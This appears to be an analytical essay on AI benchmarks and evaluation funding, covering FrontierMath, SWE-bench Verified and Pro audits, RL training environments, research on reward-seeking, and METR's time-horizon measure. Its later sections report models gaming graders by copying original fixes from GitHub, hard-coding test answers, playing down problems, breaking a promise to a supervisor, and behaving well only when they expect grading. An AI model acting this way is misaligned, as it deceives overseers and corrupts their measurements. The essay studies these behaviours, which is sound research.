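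These independent scores came from a test with many faulty problems. OpenAI's own testing found more errors than Epoch had expected, so Epoch audited the whole benchmark, using AI models to flag suspicious problems and mathematicians to check them. According to Epoch's notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By then, people had been quoting scores from the faulty version for a year and a half. OpenAI's access helped expose the errors, so the arrangement that critics disliked also improved the test's validity.

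The benefit to safety is harder to judge. Skill at mathematics is not dangerous in the way that skill at designing viruses is, so a score helps safety mostly by improving forecasts, which may lead someone to prepare earlier. One forum participant guessed that the benefit of informing the world outweighed the harm from acceleration. Another thought that contributors who had hoped to build a warning sign had instead given OpenAI a score to raise. The benefit and the harm were probably both modest. But the public needed only Epoch's scores, and Epoch could have produced those without giving OpenAI a copy of the problems if someone else had funded the benchmark.

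### What Epoch changed

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its results pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, said it had signed no nondisclosure agreement, and published the result, 2% on Tier 4.

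Epoch funded its next set of problems differently, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences. In January 2026 it released a pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. There are no known solutions to leak, but each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. Epoch alone owns the set and sells access to the verifiers, which it committed in the announcement to offering on uniform terms and never exclusively. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Any rival can have the same access, but OpenAI is still paying a nonprofit for a way to grade its models on hard mathematics. A verifier could also serve as the grader in a reinforcement learning environment.

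Models have since outgrown the original benchmark. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the top score was about 5%, and Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

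That month Epoch released a harder set, this time publishing the problems and all the code for running the test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write a proof that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four models Epoch tried solved none. Any developer can use this benchmark to choose between models, but a full run costs roughly $20,000, and it will not help much in comparing models while most score zero.

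## SWE-bench Verified, a corrected test that developers competed on

OpenAI was even more involved in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark described earlier, than in FrontierMath. It organised the correction that produced the benchmark, competed on it for eighteen months, and then, in a published audit, advised everyone to stop reporting scores on it.

### From a bug report to a graded task

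Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users there report problems as "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code and often add tests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

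Models do not see the tests. A fix passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others that already worked. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-bench was intended partly for capabilities research from the start. The team wanted benchmarks to help shape the development of language models, and released 19,000 training examples from other projects along with the test.

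The tests are the weak point, because programmers usually write them to check their own fix, not every fix that would work. In one task, the issue describes a library that ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning that the setting will disappear, in the exact words that the maintainers agreed on after the issue was written. A model that sees only the issue has almost no chance of matching that wording.

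OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. They recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and it was discarded if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because their tests might reject valid fixes. The new benchmark consists of 500 tasks selected from the rest. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect after removing impossible ones.

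### A safety measure and a launch headline

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the correction. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, had a "medium" risk level for model autonomy, and the ability to do software work unaided was a key part of that level. Impossible tasks in the test could make a model look safely below the level when it was not. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a hard subset of Verified among its tests for autonomous AI research.

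Developers also advertised their Verified scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) opens with GPT-5's score of 74.9%. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* called Opus 4.5 the first model to pass 80% and a new industry milestone.

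These comparisons were less exact than they looked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* notes that the company ran only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5%. It probably would have solved some of them, but the possible 3.4-point drop is larger than Opus 4.5's lead over its nearest rival.

### The February 2026 audit

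The top score rose by only six points in the six months after GPT-5's release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

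The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task was to make a program show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover work that the description omits. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

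The audit implies a rough ceiling on honest scores:

138 × 0.594 ≈ 82 flawed tasks

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4% of the benchmark

100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, a model scoring 80.9% had passed about 404 of the 418 fair ones, or nearly 97%. The benchmark was running out of tasks to pass, so someone who saw the score rise by a point a month might have wrongly concluded that AI progress on software was stalling.

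However, the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that were hard for o3. Tests can also be too lenient. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that the tests for 28.5% of a sample of 49 Verified tasks accepted an incorrect fix. METR's study of maintainers also suggests that many passes are undeserved. A model that scores below the ceiling on honest scores may therefore still have passed some tasks with bad fixes.

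### Memory and good guesses

OpenAI's audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the test's problems or solutions during training. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that this was likely because the tasks come from public code. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 rounds. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so scores can't be adjusted for contamination.

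Memory helps most on the flawed tasks, where it supplies what the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, but the model's reasoning included the remembered fact that a later version of the software added it. If the model that scored 80.9% had also passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it would have passed only about 373 of the 418 fair ones, or 89%. The overall score is consistent with both this figure and the 97% above.

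Then in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, far above the supposed ceiling. It passed about 469 tasks, which must have included at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. In the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forecaster who had used Verified scores to estimate how long a task AI can complete admitted they had doubted such a score was possible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model examines whether memorisation explains the improvement. According to the online notes *SWE-bench*, an AI auditor estimated the probability that each fix was memorised, and Anthropic removed any task that looked suspicious for any model from all the models' scores. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

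A strong model may also be good at guessing what the original programmer did. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge whether each Verified task's tests could reject a correct fix. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks. On average, the 30 best public submissions passed 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. The study could not determine how many of the passes on flagged tasks came from memory and how many from guessing, but in either case 83.6% was not a hard limit on scores.

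### Who gained from the corrections

The 2024 correction most helped people who needed to know how capable a model was in absolute terms. If a rule required extra safeguards once a model could fix 30% of the bugs in a test, GPT-4o would have fallen well short of that threshold on the original benchmark and exceeded it on the corrected one. A safety team using the original would have underestimated the model, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

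A developer choosing between two training methods had less to gain from the correction. Suppose one method passes 200 of 500 tasks and the other passes 215. If 82 of the tasks are impossible, both methods fail them, and removing them raises the scores from 40% and 43% to about 48% and 51%. The second method leads by 15 tasks either way. The developer did get a smaller test that was easier to run, and a public contest to win. But on validity alone, the correction favoured safety, which fits Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate.

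By 2026 this had partly reversed. Only about 14 fair tasks were left to solve, so a developer that kept every change that raised its score might have been selecting models that remembered old fixes. The audit showed developers that they needed a better measure, and OpenAI was already building new ones. A safety team learned less from the audit, because a model is clearly a capable programmer whether it passes 89% or 97% of the fair tasks.

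Hard subsets like Anthropic's are an exception. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top submissions solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all solved. A safety team that tests for dangerous ability by picking the hardest tasks may therefore pick many of the unfair ones, and a low score could falsely reassure the team.

Readers of launch announcements had the most to learn from the audit, since developers had at least seen their own models' attempts. Leads of a few points meant little. When Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the unfair tests and regraded the failed attempts, each of the top 30 submissions passed 33 to 60 more tasks. That range of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, is larger than Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the extra passes may be wrong, because 29% of failed attempts also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

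It is harder to show that either correction changed a safety decision. OpenAI says its evaluations inform such decisions, but in its posts about these audits it does not name a release that it delayed or restricted because of a corrected score.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers report *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark, until better ones were ready. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed it at Scale AI, which sells training data, to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The public tasks come from projects with licences that discourage commercial use of the code in training. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. People added written requirements so that models would not have to guess what the tests checked.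 GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the startups' tasks.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which used Claude's help to audit 100 random tasks. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the original programmer had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same thing as "is one of", and the tests passed only code that repeated the mistake.

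OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken in an AI-assisted review, and its human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. It withdrew its recommendation almost five months after the outsider's warning.

Even if 30% of the tasks were broken, a model could score above 70%, because some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass rather than impossible, and models could also look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them, a loss equal to about 16 points on the whole test. Jain found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that newer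 models generally did more of this copying than older ones.

This kind of flaw also affects rankings, because some models copy more than others. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Copying may not explain the whole change, because the two tests may reward different skills. But a developer that used Pro to choose between models could have chosen the wrong one, and a repair that prevents this is useful to capabilities research.

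*One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on a method for training coding agents, is direct evidence of such use. It used published audits to remove 113 questionable tasks from Pro and evaluated its models on the remaining 618. The audits made it easier to tell whether the training method worked.

Safety organisations use the same tools. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tracks AI progress with Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS found faults in Harbor, a program for running evaluations, while setting up its tests, and contributed fixes. Dan and colleagues later used Harbor to test their repaired version of Pro.

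That version, released in October 2026, is the most thorough repair so far. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Whenever they changed a task's instructions to fix a confirmed flaw, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. They also cut off access to GitHub and graded each fix in a fresh copy of the software, where hidden changes made by the model could not affect the result. They could not rule out that the models had memorized the original fixes, because those fixes are older than the models.

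Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and even a subset of 51 hard tasks did not separate the top four systems. Leading developers can therefore learn little from the new version about which of their models is better. Developers of smaller or cheaper models can learn more, since several of these models scored between 87% and 95%. A safety team can learn that the best models can do nearly all of this work, but few people would have doubted that by October 2026.

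The engineers' review took 404 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. A safety funder could easily pay for a repair like this, but so could any company that wanted a better test of its own models.

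## Reinforcement learning environments, which serve as both test and training material

A SWE-bench task consists of a bug description, code and tests, which developers can use either to evaluate a finished model or to train one still in development. They now buy such tasks mainly for training.

### From a graded attempt to a training update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The task is the instructions plus the grader, and the environment is everything the model can act on, such as files, tools or a simulated website. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb's site where a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel where it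 has to build a table of revenue by region. To use either as a benchmark, a tester fixes the list of tasks, averages the scores and leaves the weights unchanged.

The training program also needs to know how strongly to reinforce each attempt. A common method is group-relative scoring, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares the attempts with each other. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two pass. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.433. The program subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

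pass: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update makes the steps in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Some versions of the method skip the division, which changes the sizes of the numbers but not their signs.

Suppose one of the two passes was a reward hack, in which the model looked through the project's later history, found the original programmer's fix and copied it. The grader only runs the tests, so the hack gets +1.73, the same as the fix the model wrote itself. If someone improves the grader so that it fails the copied fix, only one of the eight attempts passes and all the scores change.

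| Attempt | Grader misses the hack | Grader catches the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Copied fix | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six failures | −0.58 | −0.38 |

With the better grader, training no longer teaches the model to copy, and it more strongly rewards actually fixing bugs. A safety funder who pays for the grader to prevent copying therefore also pays for stronger training in bug fixing.

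If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. Environment builders therefore try to match task difficulty to the model. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one pass in eight attempts is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. With 64 attempts, it is about 73%. A model can therefore learn from hard tasks, but the developer has to pay for many more attempts.

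A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, and OpenAI's engineers had to check for this by hand for SWE-bench Verified. One founder of an environment company wants a second person to solve such a task, without seeing the answer, before anyone trains on it. A developer might discard a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Benchmark designers have similar preferences, since a task that every model passes or every model fails can't show which model is better.

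### What developers buy

Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups, leading AI companies and smaller new labs. They found that developers use environments for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task, so it is practical where a reliable grader is hard to build.

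An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. This is one seller's impression, and sellers do not always know how customers use an environment after buying it. But even if the estimate is five times too high, training would still be the larger use.

Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive access to an environment costs four or five times as much as shared access. Barber and Denain cite a press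 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and they had commercial reasons to care about it. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A developer that saves $500 by buying a task with a weak grader may therefore waste several times that amount on computing and end up with a model that cheats.

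At these prices, 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which a philanthropic funder could afford. If the funder published them as a benchmark, developers would gain little training material. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, so another 500 would have added 2%.

A published method for making tasks can be much more valuable than a fixed set of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how the benchmark SWE-rebench automated the SWE-bench team's process. It started with 450,000 pull requests, used a language model to work out how to install each project, and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks. SWE-smith has a language model plant new bugs in working software and keeps those that break at least one test. Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers probably combine the two approaches, though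 that is an outside estimate. Either way, any developer with a large collection of code could run the published procedures.

Skills from building benchmarks also transfer to building environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was hard to make more tasks without lowering their quality, and a researcher at a newer lab thought the best people for this work were probably those who had created benchmarks that others use. A grant for a benchmark may therefore train someone whom an environment company later hires, even if the benchmark itself is kept secret.

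### Which evaluation methods carry over into training

Evaluation methods differ in how directly a developer can use them to train a model.

| Method | Use to a developer | Transfer to training |
|---|---|---|
| Graders that are hard to fool | Supply the scores that update the model | Direct |
| Realistic tasks | Give the model practice at work customers will pay for | Direct |
| Calibrated difficulty | Avoids computing costs on tasks that teach nothing | Direct |
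| Error bars | Help in choosing between training methods | Indirect |
| Audits of published claims | Show which tests to repair or stop using | Indirect |
| Tests withheld from developers | Very little, unless the tasks leak | Least |

Error bars are in the lower half because the training program doesn't use them when it updates the model from the score of each attempt. But the people who design the program do need them. Suppose one training method solves 40% of 500 tasks and another solves 43%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance. A developer that ignores this may adopt a change that has no effect.

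Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that such problems have held back the whole field. Researchers still rely on variants of PPO, a training algorithm from around 2016. Vinitsky thinks better algorithms exist but that nobody knows how to identify them, partly because researchers lack consistent statistical procedures. If that is right, better statistics could speed up capabilities progress considerably, since a better algorithm would improve training in every environment. But Vinitsky thinks the more important problem is that the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms by their benchmark results, which error bars alone would not solve.

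Audits also differ in whom they help. Independent scores, such as Epoch's for o3, mainly inform the public, while audits that identify specific bad tasks, as the audits of SWE-Bench Pro did, also help developers.

Withholding a test from the public limits its value for training only if AI developers cannot get it either. FrontierMath was not public, but OpenAI had most of the solutions. A funder who wants to limit how much a test advances capabilities should therefore ask who will hold the tasks and who can run the grader, as well as whether the test is public.

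### Whether better graders make training safer

Training on bad graders is itself dangerous, which is a reason for funders not to leave graders to the developers, even if that table might lead them to. A grader that misses a hack rewards the model for cheating, and the model may go on to cheat where the stakes are higher than in a coding exercise.

There is evidence that models pick up bad behavior from flawed training environments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with built-in loopholes, including one that let models tamper with their own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely do things like writing the expected test answers directly into their code and playing down problems in their work.

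The size of the effect seems to depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them, which the nonprofit EleutherAI built to study how reward hacking develops. Getting models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than EleutherAI expected. It suspected that the Qwen 3 models it was using tend not to apply hacking learned on one problem to others. When it trained models on examples of hacking instead, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models began hacking other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

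Better graders probably make training safer, at least for some models. But developers already pay for robust graders because reward hacking wastes their money, so a grant may only get a flaw fixed a few weeks sooner. A grant would probably help more where customers would struggle to notice cheating, since developers have less commercial reason to look there. Work on grading honesty or the completeness of a report might therefore be a better use of funding than another check on whether a program passes its tests.

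### Models that aim at the grader

Even if a grader caught every hack, a model might still do the right thing only because it expects the grader to reward it. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and Alex Meinke of the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). In one example, a well-known game-playing program steered a boat in circles for a high score. It was hacking its reward but was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A language model can also be reward-seeking without hacking anything, for example if it notices that it could write the test answers into its code but solves the task properly because a grader would probably catch the hack.

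Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developer intended can behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers measured

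gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader opposes it).

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference even when it conflicts with the users'. The documents need to describe this conflict because in early experiments they gave only one party's preference, and models treated the other parties as sharing it, so the researchers could not tell whose preference a model was following. They checked the final method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party each time.

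They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The later versions generally sided more with the grader on coding style. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, which suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

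Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
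| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is also worrying, because someone who tested only that copy would have found a fairly honest model whose honesty depended on its prediction of what a grader would reward. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe a product OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also report a result that supports building better graders. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, to hack its rewards. The hacking-trained version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had absorbed the hacking less deeply, changed much less. If training on hacks makes a model more reward-seeking, removing hacks from training should help.

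But the original model already had a gap of 33 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, points out that even with a perfect grader, a model could behave badly where grading is absent or can no longer affect it. A perfect grader also cannot penalise a reward-seeker that always gives the right answer. In the example with eight attempts, an honest fix earns +2.65 whether the model wanted to fix the bug or only feared that the grader would catch it cheating.

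A better grader could therefore turn a model that cheats into one that behaves well only when it expects to be caught. This would improve the model's behavior during training but make the remaining problem harder to see. Meinke thinks the Hugging Face break-in is an example of what can follow. Training had presumably never rewarded breaking into that company, so on this account the models did it because they had learned to pursue high scores in general. This is one researcher's interpretation, though it fits CSIS's account that the models used what they found to cheat on the evaluation.

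The trend in o3 may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a December attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

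### Why more environments may not help

Training on more varied tasks often removes bad habits, because a shortcut that works in one environment fails in another. It is less likely to remove reward-seeking, because every training environment has a grader to please.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model of a program that can succeed either through skills specific to each environment or by reasoning about what the grader rewards. If reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do, then adding more varied environments makes the program more likely to end up relying on it. The post presents this as a hypothesis and warns that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader.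 Still, the model gives a reason to worry about realistic, varied tasks even when their graders are flawless.

This could happen through group-relative scoring. In the earlier example with the better grader, the model might have thought about the grader in two of the eight attempts, the honest fix and one failure. Those two would average (2.65 − 0.38) ÷ 2, or about +1.13, while the other six would average −0.38. The update would therefore make thinking about the grader more common, although the grader checked only whether the bug was fixed. On a single task this could be a coincidence that another task cancels out, but over thousands of tasks the habit will tend to spread if it is correlated with success.

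Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that it follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and here the scores replace reproductive success. In the example, the covariance is (2.65 − 0.38) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.28, which is positive, so the trait spreads. They tested their version of the equation on language models trained with group-relative scoring, and its estimates closely tracked the actual changes in the traits.

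In early December, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It presents a related framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. The o3 results cannot show how much of the growth in reward-seeking comes from faulty graders, which better evaluation methods can fix, and how much comes from training against graders at all. Measurements like these could help separate the two causes.

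The tests for reward-seeking are also evaluation research, but they would be awkward to use as training material. To get one measurement, Højmark and colleagues had to train two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents and run both through hundreds of attempts, which is far too slow for scoring individual attempts during training. They recommend using the method to check models periodically during training, which could reveal that a model's good behaviour is unreliable before anyone relies on it. A developer could also use the results to choose between training methods, which would select for models that depend less on the grader. A safety funder would have little reason to object to this use unless models learned to recognise the test. Some models already recognise simpler versions that state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users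 because it thought the graders would reward that.

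## METR's time horizon, a public measure of long autonomous work

METR's time horizon estimates how long a task an AI model can complete on its own, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. METR bases the estimate on automatically graded software tasks, the kind that developers buy for training. Philanthropists pay for most of METR's work, and its graph of time horizons over time is now probably the best-known result in AI evaluation. The time horizon is therefore a good case for examining how publishing evaluation research affects both safety and capabilities.

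### From human times to a horizon

An ordinary benchmark stops being useful after a few years, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones pass nearly every task. Rein told AXRP that to follow progress for longer, people had to compare results on different benchmarks and judge for themselves how much harder the newer ones were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long people take to complete them.

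METR's 170 tasks take a person between one second and 30 hours. In a three-second task, the person picks out the shell script from four file names. In an eight-hour task, they speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

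Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *x* = 2 and the model should succeed about 88% of the time. On a four-hour task, *x* = −2 and it should succeed about 12% of the time. The success rate is 80% when *x* is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 60 ÷ 2^1.39, or about 23 minutes.

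The curves for real models are flatter than this. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 12% | 23% |

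With the flatter curve, the 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. Someone who gives half-hour tasks to a model with a one-hour horizon should expect it to fail about a third of them.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. People often mistake it for the time a model can work before it gets stuck, but models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

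The human times also come from people who were new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues used some real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. The headline time horizon would badly mislead a company that wants to know whether a model can replace its experienced staff.

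### The trend and the single scores

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later version of the test with 228 tasks, estimated growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

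Scores for single models are much less certain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, and even at the faster rate, horizons take more than a year to grow that much. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

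The trend in METR's time horizons can be accurate even if the individual horizons are wrong, because much of the error affects all models alike. If METR picked easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, and the trend line would be too high but about as steep. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by treating the human times as uncertain. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and also affect the slope.

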